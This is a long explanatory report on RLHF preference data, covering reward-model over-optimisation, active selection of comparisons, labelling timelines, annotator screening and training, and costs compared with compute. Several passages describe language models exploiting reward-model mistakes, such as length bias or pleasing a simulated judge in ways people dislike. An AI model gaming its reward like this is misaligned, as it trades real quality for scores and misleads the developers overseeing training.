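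This happens because training searches for high scores, and an answer can get a high score by being good or by hitting one of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives far too high a score to one bad answer in 500. If the language model writes a single answer, the chance of hitting that mistake is 0.2%. If it writes 512 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a simple optimisation method that Stiennon and colleagues also tried, the chance is about 64%. Reinforcement learning is a different procedure, but it also makes rare high-scoring answers more common.

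The mistakes can be as ordinary as a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, some of which shortened them. Other people preferred the shorter, improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. A preference for length hardly matters when the two summaries are about equally long, but training will make the language model write more if that raises its score.

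Anthropic's researchers checked for over-optimisation without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained a language model against the first and scored its answers with the second. Overfitting grew as training went on, and larger reward models were more robust. The method can't detect mistakes that both reward models share, such as a bias towards long answers learned from the labellers in both halves.

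They also measured how far training had moved the language model from its starting point, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the KL divergence, which moved the model towards outputs where the reward model had been trained on fewer examples.

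A developer can stop training early or use a stronger penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. InstructGPT's developers had people compare mostly outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, and only some from afterwards. Training further requires judgements of the current model's outputs, so a project usually needs the first batch of judgements plus another for each additional round.

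Old labels stay useful, though. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons. They trained the second on all of these plus 12,779 comparisons between human summaries and those of a newer model, and some smaller sets. They trained every reward model on all the comparisons they had collected by then, because a new batch only has to correct the reward model where the language model's outputs have changed.

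Christiano and colleagues requested labels half as often each time the number of training steps doubled. If the rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, the total grows with $\log t$, so each doubling of the length of training needs the same number of extra labels. This suited games and robots with fixed goals, but a language model that learns to do new kinds of work might need labels more often. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that the rule would apply to language models.

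### Choosing what to ask

Some comparisons teach a reward model much more than others. Let $d$ be the score of the answer a person chose minus the score of the other answer. The model gives that choice a probability of $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Training increases $\log \sigma(d)$, whose slope, $1 - \sigma(d)$, determines how strongly the label pushes the two scores apart. The slope is 0.05 if the model gave the choice a 95% probability and 0.8 if it gave the choice a 20% probability. A developer would save labour by skipping comparisons whose results are predictable.

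It isn't enough to look for pairs that the reward model rates at 50%, because people may be evenly divided about them, and then one more choice adds very little. This is why Asghari and colleagues go by disagreement among their hundred variants, and pick the pair of answers that maximises

$$\mathrm{Var}_Z\left[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\right],$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the answers, and $Z$ numbers the variants. If all hundred variants put the chance at 50%, the variance is zero and nobody needs to judge the pair. If half of them say 90% and half say 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a human choice would show which half was wrong. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in 2017 with only three predictors, picking from about ten times as many pairs of clips as they showed people. Asghari and colleagues attach the variants to one shared network,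 which adds well under 5% to its size.

The tenfold saving is relative to up-front labelling, on a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family with 200,000 varied prompts. Many developers already relabel between rounds, and they would save less, because even relabelling every 25,600 choices worked much better than labelling up front in the same experiments. Earlier work on choosing comparisons cleverly, usually with a narrower range of prompts, had reported twofold to fivefold savings.

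The simulated judge that supplied the training labels also scored the final test, so if the language model learned to please that judge in ways real people wouldn't like, its score would still improve. Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with people and with a simulated judge that never made mistakes, which suggests what might change with real judges. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful. On most Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Asghari and colleagues' judge isn't perfectly consistent, since it draws each choice at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, so switching to human labels might reduce performance less in their case.

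Fresh labels can also be wasted if the training method is unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods which updated the model after every batch improved it for a while, but then its performance collapsed. They fixed this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without it, they would have had to stop early or train more slowly, and the same labels would have produced a worse model.

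Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue for collecting human judgements only on differences in reward that could change which answers a system ought to give. Judging which of two bad answers is worse is unnecessary. They analyse a multi-armed bandit, a simplified setting in which the system repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. Its regret, the total it loses by not always picking the best option, grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ after $T$ rounds, where $\beta$ balances higher reward against staying close to familiar answers. With $\beta = 1$ the regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Like the reward model results, this implies that the last improvements need by far the most labels.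 The numbers don't transfer directly to language models, which can write an almost unlimited number of answers.

Another approach is to let the reward model label the new answers. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the language model writes several answers to each prompt in every round, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. This gives the language model feedback on its current answers with no new human work. But the reward model gets no new data on what people want, so its mistakes remain. One such mistake in the early experiments was a strong bias towards long answers.

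### How much will future systems need?

In 2022 Hilton asked how much human data it would take in the long run to align AI systems, that is, to make them try to do what people want. He thought the answer should affect what researchers work on now. If alignment needs a lot of data, developers will have to delegate the labelling to many people, and will need good instructions, quality control and protection against labellers who make errors on purpose. If it needs only a little, developers can examine every example closely and perhaps consult the public about each one.

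Several of his considerations suggest that the amount will fall. Larger models learn a given task from fewer examples, particularly after training on a lot of ordinary text. Training may take many rounds, of which only the last few need very careful data. A model might also learn without labels how people evaluate answers, and then need only a few human examples to learn that it should aim for a good evaluation. An instruction to do what people intend contains very little information if the model already understands it.

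A training run might still need many human judgements, for several reasons. A reward is a single number, so reinforcement learning systems learn little from each example, and those that learn simple video games from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of examples. Learning without labels might fail, or might go wrong in ways that nobody notices. A model that knows exactly how people will evaluate it can also exploit the evaluation more easily. And as models take on harder and more specialised work, people will have more to tell them about how to do it.

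One researcher replied that a good target would be under a few hundred hours of human feedback. That would keep the extra cost of making a system safe, often called the alignment tax, low enough for developers to pay easily. He expected training to rely heavily on unlabelled data, but admitted that this was mostly intuition. He had also suggested that methods should need at most 100 times as much human data as RLHF.

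Hilton pointed out that these two limits are far apart. RLHF projects had already used thousands of hours, so a hundred times as much would be hundreds of thousands. He agreed that alignment might eventually need little data, but he didn't think a low budget was necessary. He argued that developers would probably accept an alignment tax of more than 1% of total training costs, because people don't want to die, and that this could pay for considerably more than a hundredfold increase in hours.

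The two positions are compatible if the lower figure is a target and the higher one is what developers could afford if the target proves too optimistic. Asghari and colleagues' result gives some reason to think the target is achievable. At 57 seconds per comparison, their method would cut judging time from about 3,200 hours (200,000 comparisons) to about 320 (20,000), if it worked as well with real people as with the simulated judge.

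A few hundred hours of judging is enough only when judgements are short. In 300 hours people can make about 19,000 comparisons of brief chat replies, but only about 165 first comparisons of the professional work in OpenAI's GDPval study, at 109 minutes each. That is far too few if developers need thousands of judgements on work of that kind. In 300,000 hours people could make about 165,000 of them, but those people would all have to be qualified to judge the work.

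## How many weeks does it take to collect the judgements?

Judging 100,000 pairs of short chat replies takes about 1,600 hours. A hundred people could do that in less than a week, but a developer is unlikely to have usable labels that soon, because people have to learn the task first and someone has to check their work afterwards.

A formula separates these delays from the judging itself:

$$T = S + R \times \left(\frac{n\,k\,t}{J\,h} + d\right).$$

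$T$ is the calendar time in weeks, and $S$ is the weeks of setup before the real judging starts. The labels arrive in $R$ rounds. In each round, $k$ people judge each of $n$ items and spend $t$ hours on each judgement, so a round contains $nkt$ hours of work. $J$ judges each put in $h$ productive hours a week, so the judging in a round takes $nkt/(Jh)$ weeks. $d$ is the part of a round's turnaround that doesn't depend on the number of judges, such as the time to prepare the outputs and check the labels.

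### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons and has 100 judges who each work 25 productive hours a week, for a total of 2,500 hours. At 57 seconds per comparison, the time annotators took to compare short chat replies, the judging takes 0.6 weeks. At 419 seconds, the time for long answers, it takes 4.7 weeks. If three people judge each pair of long answers, it takes 14 weeks.

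The totals also depend on setup and turnaround times. The table assumes four weeks of setup and five rounds of 20,000 comparisons, each with a fixed turnaround of half a week, but real projects vary widely.

| Type of comparison | Hours of judging | Judging only, 100 judges | Total, 100 judges | Total, 200 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 seconds, one judge | 1,600 | 0.6 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 6.8 weeks |
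| 419 seconds, one judge | 11,600 | 4.7 weeks | 11.2 weeks | 8.8 weeks |
| 419 seconds, three judges | 34,900 | 14.0 weeks | 20.5 weeks | 13.5 weeks |

Doubling the number of judges saves seven weeks on the slowest job and about two days on the quickest. Adding judges can't bring any of these projects below 6.5 weeks, because the setup and the five turnarounds alone take that long. It also doesn't change the hours of judging, so a developer who pays by the hour pays the same, apart from the cost of training the extra people.

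The number of rounds has a similar effect. If the developer split the same 100,000 comparisons into ten rounds instead of five, the amount of judging would stay the same, but the project would take two and a half weeks longer.

### A six-week contract

Many developers buy their labels from a supplier. Lambert writes that under a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the supplier delivers a batch of labels every week for about six weeks. Before deliveries start, the two sides agree on long instructions full of special cases and priorities. They spend the early weeks working out how the instructions need to change, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer hopes to see the labels improve its model by the fourth or fifth week.

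Some of the setup therefore happens during the rounds. A buyer that discarded the first two of six equal batches would pay for six weeks of judging and keep four, which has the same effect as raising $n$ by half.

The buyer can also cause delays. Lambert warns that it needs its training software, tests and plans for using the data ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise it can't tell the supplier what to improve while there is still time, and the labels become outdated. In his example, a team buying human preferences for the first time can't get a worthwhile improvement from them before the contract ends.

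Getting a contract can also take a long time, especially for a buyer without a large budget or a famous name. Suppliers often discount early batches to win customers, but according to Lambert, some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. These delays don't appear in published accounts of training runs, which usually start with the first batch. Lambert's figures come from his own experience of the market, not a survey. He adds in *Lecture 8* that the industry has become far more complex now that it also deals in environments, simulated settings where AI systems practise tasks.

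### One batch a week

When a developer fixes the length of a round, as Anthropic and Meta did with their weekly batches, a shortage of judges leads to a smaller batch and not a later one. Setting the round to one week and solving the formula for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{J\,h\,(1-d)}{k\,t}.$$

Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), lists the size of all 14 of its batches of comparisons. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, about 45 times as many. Meta attributes the growth to adding annotators and to existing ones becoming quicker. Each comparison also took more work, as the average conversation grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Meta didn't publish the number of annotators, but the times from the worked example give a rough estimate. At 25 hours a week each, the first batch would have needed between 4 and 26 people and the last between 160 and 1,160. The annotators also wrote the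 prompts, so the lower figures are probably too low.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weeks, almost half of them in the last three. It didn't pass 100,000 until the fifth week. A schedule based on the final week's rate would have allowed less than three days for that many.

Anthropic worked on a much smaller scale. In the last phase of the project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers produced 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, or roughly 4,400 a week. The 20 or so most prolific workers produced about 80% of the data, so counting everyone who has signed up can badly overstate $J$.

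Anthropic's crowdworkers also had to wait for replies. For part of the project they talked to a system that usually wrote 16 replies and showed only those that a reward model scored highest. This system was slower, and Anthropic raised the workers' pay after they pointed that out. The time per judgement, $t$, therefore includes any time the judge spends waiting for an answer, and a developer can shorten that wait with faster computers.

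The computing between batches can be quick by comparison. For its 70-billion-parameter model, Meta ran 200 to 400 steps of reinforcement learning at about 330 seconds each, or between 18 and 37 hours in total. That excludes training the reward model, testing the result and any failed attempts. Meta numbered only five versions of its RLHF model over the 14 batches, so it seems to have released a new version about every three weeks, even though labels arrived weekly.

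There is good evidence that fresh labels are worth some delay. In a fairer test than the lopsided one described earlier, Anthropic's researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's comparisons all covered the earliest system's replies, while the other's were drawn equally from the earliest system, the best-of-several system and the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The researchers caution that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which may account for some of the gain.

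Each new round of comparisons also tends to be harder to judge than the last. As Llama 2 improved, annotators more often said that one reply was only negligibly better than the other or that they were unsure. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on replies from the earliest system, but 67% on replies from the weekly models. A schedule based on the speed and agreement of the first round is therefore likely to be optimistic.

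### Choosing and training the judges

The setup can be very short if a developer is willing to trust people's judgement. Anthropic began with workers in the United States who had a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Its researchers didn't test how well these workers judged replies. Instead, they read some of the workers' conversations and kept working with the people they liked, on the theory that people who write well and have interesting discussions are also good at telling which reply is better. They also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site, where hourly pay made careful work easier to encourage, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster. The workers' choices weren't very reliable by the researchers' own standard, matching the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time.

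OpenAI was more selective in hiring labellers for InstructGPT. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), it hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better. It revised their instructions during the project. If all 40 worked 25 hours a week, the 500 to 3,800 hours of ranking estimated earlier would have taken them between half a week and four weeks.

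Meta made candidates for its Llama 2 work pass four tests:

- A timed test of about 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue.
- A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics, ranking and writing answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time.
- In a set of 31 grading and ranking questions, candidates had to agree with Meta's own team more than 26 times.
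- Candidates wrote answers to at least 6 prompts out of 18, and Meta's staff marked them by hand.

Meta's third test required at least 87% agreement, yet the researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The test questions must have been more clear-cut than ordinary comparisons, or hardly anyone would have passed.

Meta doesn't say how many candidates passed. Three projects outside RLHF suggest how much pass rates vary. *SLVMBench* (2026) describes a team that gave annotators three hours of training on how to refine questions about videos, then a trial task. Nine in ten passed on the first attempt. The team retrained the rest and dropped anyone who kept failing.

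*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports that only 40% of people passed the first test of recognising emotions in recorded speech. Using clips with stronger emotions was meant to make the test easier, but the pass rate fell to 23.5%. On a later version, 55.9% passed. Agreement between annotators barely changed, at 37.9% with the first test and 41.3% with the later one. The paper concludes that stricter tests improve the data slightly at best and that complicated ones can slow the work for little benefit.

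*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest screening. The work required people who could correct detailed descriptions of videos, down to the difference between a camera moving forward and one zooming in. More than 600 people applied. The published figures for how many succeeded conflict, ranging from the top 3% to about 100 people.

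| Project | Task | Share who passed | Applicants needed for 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLVMBench* | Refining questions about videos | 90% at the first attempt | About 110 |
| *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* | Recognising emotions in speech | 23.5–55.9% | About 180–430 |
| Cen and colleagues | Correcting video descriptions | About 3–17% | About 600–3,300 |

After passing the exams, Cen and colleagues' annotators started by labelling simple features, such as the camera angle or whether the picture shakes. Those with a strong record after more than 300 videos could move up to correcting descriptions. An AI system wrote a draft, the annotator explained what was wrong with it, and the system rewrote it. New correctors practised on 100 examples that the researchers had already checked, comparing their own criticisms with the experts'. The most accurate correctors became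 reviewers, who checked everyone else's work. About 20 people became correctors and about 8 became reviewers. Correctors earned a bonus when reviewers found no mistakes in their work, and reviewers earned extra for finding mistakes.

A new annotator usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Cen and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in their project and the main reason they limited their first release to about 4,000 videos. Correcting one video took about 15 minutes, and anyone who wanted promotion to reviewer had to complete at least ten a day. By a rough calculation, 20 correctors working at that pace could finish 4,000 videos in four working weeks, which is less time than it usually took to train one annotator.

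Annotators with relevant expertise learned faster. Most were film-makers, game artists or other professionals, and they typically scored 80–90% within two or three exams. A few keen beginners, including some of the researchers, also reached a professional standard, but took more than three months. Choosing between two chat replies requires much less specialised vocabulary, so most RLHF projects can probably train people faster.

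The long preparation, or at least the checking, seems to have helped. When Cen and colleagues trained a model on the annotators' original criticisms, it could tell a corrected description from the faulty draft 73% of the time. When they used the criticisms that the reviewers had checked, the figure was 90%. They didn't test a model trained on criticisms from untrained people.

A developer can skip most of this setup for later models if it keeps its judges working, because annotators who already know the task can start on the next project straight away. If it lets them go after each project, it has to start again.

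### When a batch fails inspection

Checking the labels adds to the turnaround, and redoing bad ones can add much more. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, inspectors check a random 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of those labels are wrong, a different annotator redoes the whole batch.

For a batch of 100, this means checking 20 labels and rejecting the batch if three or more are wrong. A batch with 5 wrong labels would fail about one time in twenty, and a batch with 18 would fail about three times in four. The agreement between experts in OpenAI's GDPval study implies an error rate of roughly 18% for a single judge, so this rule would reject most batches of difficult comparisons. It suits tasks where the inspector can be confident of the right answer.

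Each failed batch has to be judged twice, and the second annotator can't start until the inspectors have finished with the first one's work. A developer can avoid some of this by inspecting labels as they come in, so that a careless annotator learns of the problem before finishing the batch. Meta's content managers approved annotations by hand, corrected small faults and gave feedback on the ones they rejected. Anthropic checked much less and relied on many labels from different people, which saved time but left more mistakes in the data.

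### Experts with other jobs

Twenty-five hours a week is a reasonable figure for someone whose main job is labelling. A physician who judges medical answers in the evening might manage five. When a task needs such experts, both $J$ and $h$ are small, because few people qualify and those who do already have other work.

Suppose a developer wants three experts to judge each of 1,000 comparisons of professional work, and each judgement takes 109 minutes, the GDPval figure. The judging would take 5,450 hours, which the 100 full-time annotators in the worked example could finish in just over two weeks. A hundred professionals with five spare hours a week would need 11 weeks, and 20 of them would need more than a year.

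Experts in one field usually can't replace experts in another, so the average availability of judges can be misleading. GDPval's grading requires 45 comparisons per occupation for each AI system, which takes at least 45 hours. If an occupation has ten graders who each give five hours a week, they finish in about a week. If it has only three, they need three weeks, and the full results aren't complete until the slowest occupation has finished. If that occupation is pharmacy, finding two more pharmacists would save more time than hiring fifty people from well-staffed occupations.

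Suppliers book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a developer can only move quickly if it knows what expertise it will need before it has a model for the experts to judge. That is hard to predict, because which experts would be most useful depends on the model's weaknesses.

### When the wait holds up training

Collecting labels delays a project only if it takes longer than the work that can be done in the meantime. In the worked example, the job with one judge per long answer took 11.2 weeks. If the rest of the project needed 12 weeks and could run alongside it, collecting the labels would add nothing to the schedule. If the rest needed eight weeks, collecting the labels would add about three.

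Anthropic's researchers did most of their experiments on the comparisons they already had while crowdworkers produced new ones from the weekly models. Meta trained its first reward models on public datasets of comparisons until its own labels arrived, and kept those datasets in the mixture because they did no harm. When a new version of the model was ready, annotators compared its replies with those of the previous version, and Meta used these judgements both to test whether the new version was better and as training data.

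People also write example answers that a language model learns from before RLHF begins, and these have no such deadline. Lambert points out that they are less urgent because they don't depend on what the current model produces. A developer can order them months ahead.

A developer can't order fresh judgements until the model exists. How long it can put them off depends partly on the training method. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward models for Llama 3, its next generation of models, on all the comparisons collected so far. It used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on people's choices without a reward model. A late batch would therefore have delayed direct preference optimisation more than reward model training. Annotators sometimes also edited the answer they had chosen to improve it, which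 gave Meta a better example but took them longer.

Very frequent updates are much harder to schedule around human judges. Google DeepMind's method, with its batches of 64 choices, would need about 310 rounds. If each round took a day, the training would last ten months. If judges were on call around the clock and returned each batch within an hour, the training would take about 13 days, but the judges would spend much of that time waiting. Larger batches need fewer rounds but lose some of the benefit of fresh labels.

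*RLHF Workflow* reports that collecting human judgements during training is usually infeasible for open-source projects with limited resources, so it uses labels from a reward model instead.

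## What does human preference data cost?

An ordinary annotator's comparison of two short chat replies costs well under a dollar, while an expert's comparison of two pieces of professional work can cost several hundred dollars. The price depends mostly on how long the judgement takes and the hourly rate. Published figures are hard to compare because some cover only the judge's pay, while others also include the supplier's margin, quality checks or prompt writing.

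### Prices per comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human labels with AI ones, estimates that a human label costs $0.67. The estimate is based on the prices of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. The average example had 304 words, or just over six units. Reading 304 words takes about 76 seconds, so the price would be roughly $32 per hour of reading. The estimate leaves out experts' higher rates and the cost of training annotators.

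A research team in China paid less per judgement. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that human annotation cost 6.3 yuan per pair, with three annotators labelling each one. That was about $0.90 per pair, or $0.30 per judgement, at the exchange rate of the time.

Commercial prices are higher. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts a human preference at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes at more than $10 per prompt, compared with less than a cent for an AI label. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) uses $0.30 to $0.67 for ordinary annotators, $5 to $50 for experts in a field and over $100 for rare specialists. Sarr gives no source for the expert prices. He thinks quality control, platform fees and project management can double or triple the direct cost, which would bring his price for ordinary annotators close to Lambert's.

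### Prices per hour

The lowest published wages are far below any of these rates. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI was criticized for outsourcing work on ChatGPT's safety to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) says AI laboratories now pay from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for experts. Lu writes for a recruitment company and doesn't say which experts earn the top rate.

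Advertised rates can overstate what people earn. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the writer circe describes a friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy, who worked for a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. If he spent equal time on each, he averaged $37.50. He also did two hours of unpaid onboarding, and he earned nothing for questions that the AI system solved too quickly, because the platform considered them too easy. The buyer pays for more than one person's time on each finished question, because other mathematicians have to approve it.

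Physicians charge several times as much. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce and check training data, advertised for oncologists at $130 to $170 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over six weeks, so each would earn at least $15,600. CloudFactory, a labelling company, gives a rate of about $150 an hour for physicians.

A much higher figure, up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, appears in research on medical AI. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) repeats it from an earlier paper without identifying who paid that much or for what work, and uses it to estimate that a medical label that takes five minutes costs about $42. Mercor's advertisement is better evidence of the usual rate because it is an offer to the people who would do the work. Mercor's margin doesn't explain the difference. It pays contractors about two thirds of what it charges, so an oncologist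 who earns $170 an hour would cost the laboratory about $255 an hour.

The table multiplies four hourly rates by the judging times measured earlier in the report. It shows pay only, without the supplier's margin.

| Hourly pay | Short chat replies (57 seconds) | Long answers (419 seconds) | Professional work (109 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.24 | $1.75 | $27 |
| $50 | $0.79 | $5.82 | $91 |
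| $150 | $2.38 | $17.46 | $273 |
| $500 | $7.92 | $58.19 | $908 |

Most of the published prices per comparison fall within the first two columns. The last column shows why expert judgement of long tasks costs far more. A thousand comparisons of professional work, each judged by three experts, take 5,450 hours. That would cost about $820,000 in pay at $150 an hour, or about $1.2 million with a margin like Mercor's.

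Demand has been moving towards more expensive data. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OtherSide AI, told Goldman that the data he needed had gone from middle-school level to expert level within a couple of years. Neal Shah, whose company was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, said his labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because he needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers. He was trying to reduce the cost by using healthcare students and college professors.

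### The bill for Llama 2

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Lambert estimated that its preference data had cost about $20 million. A few days later, in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he lowered this to about $8 million because he had confused prompts with turns, the individual exchanges in a conversation. He counted four turns per prompt, but dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, and he doesn't explain how he reached $8 million. He expected the whole project to have cost $20 million to $45 million, so preference data would be 18% to 40% of the total.

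Lambert's estimate of $8 million for Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons works out to $5.64 each. Sarr estimates $300,000 to $670,000 for a round million of them, less than a tenth of Lambert's total. Both are outside estimates, and Meta hasn't published what it paid.

The gap between the two prices is mostly a difference in time per comparison. A price of $0.67 for a 57-second comparison is about $42 an hour, and $5.64 for a 419-second comparison is about $48. The two estimates therefore imply similar hourly rates if Sarr's price is for quick comparisons and Lambert's is for slow ones. Llama 2's annotators probably needed several minutes per comparison, since the average conversation in the last batch took about three minutes just to read. Llama 2's preference data is therefore more likely to have cost several million dollars than several hundred thousand.

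A smaller developer with the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes could buy about 89,000 comparisons at $5.64 each, or 50,000 at $10.

### What laboratories spend and suppliers earn

Lu, citing a 2025 investigation by *Time* magazine, reports that each major AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated training data. That covers much more than preferences, including example answers and difficult problems with known solutions. No published figure gives the cost of judgements separately.

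The suppliers' revenue is a check on the claim. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected to earn $2 billion in 2025. Lu also cites a market research firm's estimate that the whole market for collecting and labelling data was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and would grow by 28% a year, which implies about $4.8 billion in 2025. Five laboratories spending $1 billion each would have spent more than that, and labelling companies also have other customers, such as developers of self-driving cars. Either the market estimate is too low, or fewer than five laboratories spent that much, or the $1 billion includes people the laboratories hire directly.

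More recent figures make $1 billion look plausible for the largest laboratories. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a Mercor financial document obtained by the news site The Information. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had paid all of that in equal shares, each would have been spending about $370 million a year with Mercor alone, but some of the money came from smaller laboratories.

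Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the June rate was double the rate four months earlier. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

Most of this money goes to the contractors. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Mercor pays them 60–70% of what it bills, and more than $4 million a day in total. At an average of $100 an hour, $4 million would pay for 40,000 hours of work a day, or 5,000 eight-hour shifts.

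Mercor wants to keep a larger share of what its customers pay. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it forecasts 56% by 2030. At that margin, if contractors remain its main direct cost, a laboratory would pay more than $2 for each dollar that reaches a contractor, compared with about $1.50 now. The forecast also depends on other customers replacing much of the business from model developers, which Mercor expects to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

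All these numbers come from leaks, investors' documents and executives' announcements, because Mercor and its competitors Surge AI and Turing are private companies that don't publish accounts. Revenue can also change quickly when a few customers provide most of it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and 茄子 reports that the work had not resumed by July.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

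Zhu and Kang argue that human data is the main marginal cost of a frontier model, by which they mean the cost of the final training run, without the data centre or earlier research. They compared the 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the computing cost of the final training runs of six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. Total labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the total computing cost.

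The two totals don't cover the same work. The labelling total includes everything these companies sold in a year, for every customer, model and experiment, but leaves out contractors that laboratories hire directly. The computing total includes one run for each of six models. None of the six is a Google model, although Google has long been a customer of Scale AI.

A rough correction multiplies the ratio by the share of labelling revenue that came from model developers and divides it by the amount of computing that goes into developing a model for each unit in its final run:

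$$\text{corrected ratio} = 3.1 \times \frac{f}{m}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of revenue that came from model developers and $m$ is the computing multiple. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts $m$ between 1.2 and 4, to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. If $f$ was 91%, as at Mercor in 2026, the corrected ratio is between 0.7 and 2.4. If $f$ was only 50%, it is between 0.4 and 1.3. We therefore can't tell from Zhu and Kang's data which cost was larger, even before counting the models they left out.

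Their estimate of growth is weaker still. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. If the labelling companies earned a combined $2 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean they earned only about $23 million in 2023. Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 alone is a third of that. The 88 is more likely an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a small company that grew a hundredfold counts as much as a large one that grew modestly. Zhu and Kang largely attribute the figure to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue faster than any company before it, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

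They also examine two models whose developers published how much computing and data they used. Training MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times the computing cost. Training SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, cost $360 in computing and used 600 samples. At the same price per sample, the data would have cost $60,000, about 167 times the computing cost.

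Zhu and Kang note that human data would still cost more than computing in both cases if their assumed price per sample were ten times too high. Computing would cost more only if the price fell below $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1, or $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL, and an expert who writes and checks a hard problem surely costs more than that. But the calculation assumes that people made every sample, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that developers can also produce training data with another model. It also leaves out the cost of the starting model, since the $360 spent on computing for SkyRL-SQL paid only for further training. And developers can reuse problems whose answers a program can check, unlike on-policy feedback, which spreads the cost of those problems over every model that trains on them.

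Llama 2 allows a more direct comparison, because Meta published both the number of preference comparisons and the computing time. Sarr notes that the 70-billion-parameter model's initial training on ordinary text took 1,720,320 hours on graphics processors, which cost $4.3 million at his price of $2.50 an hour. Lambert's figure of $8 million for the preference data is nearly twice that, while Sarr's figure of $670,000 is about a sixth of it. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give costs about twice as high as owning the hardware, so the computing might have cost Meta only about $2 million. Whether the preference data cost more than the computing depends on which labelling price is right.

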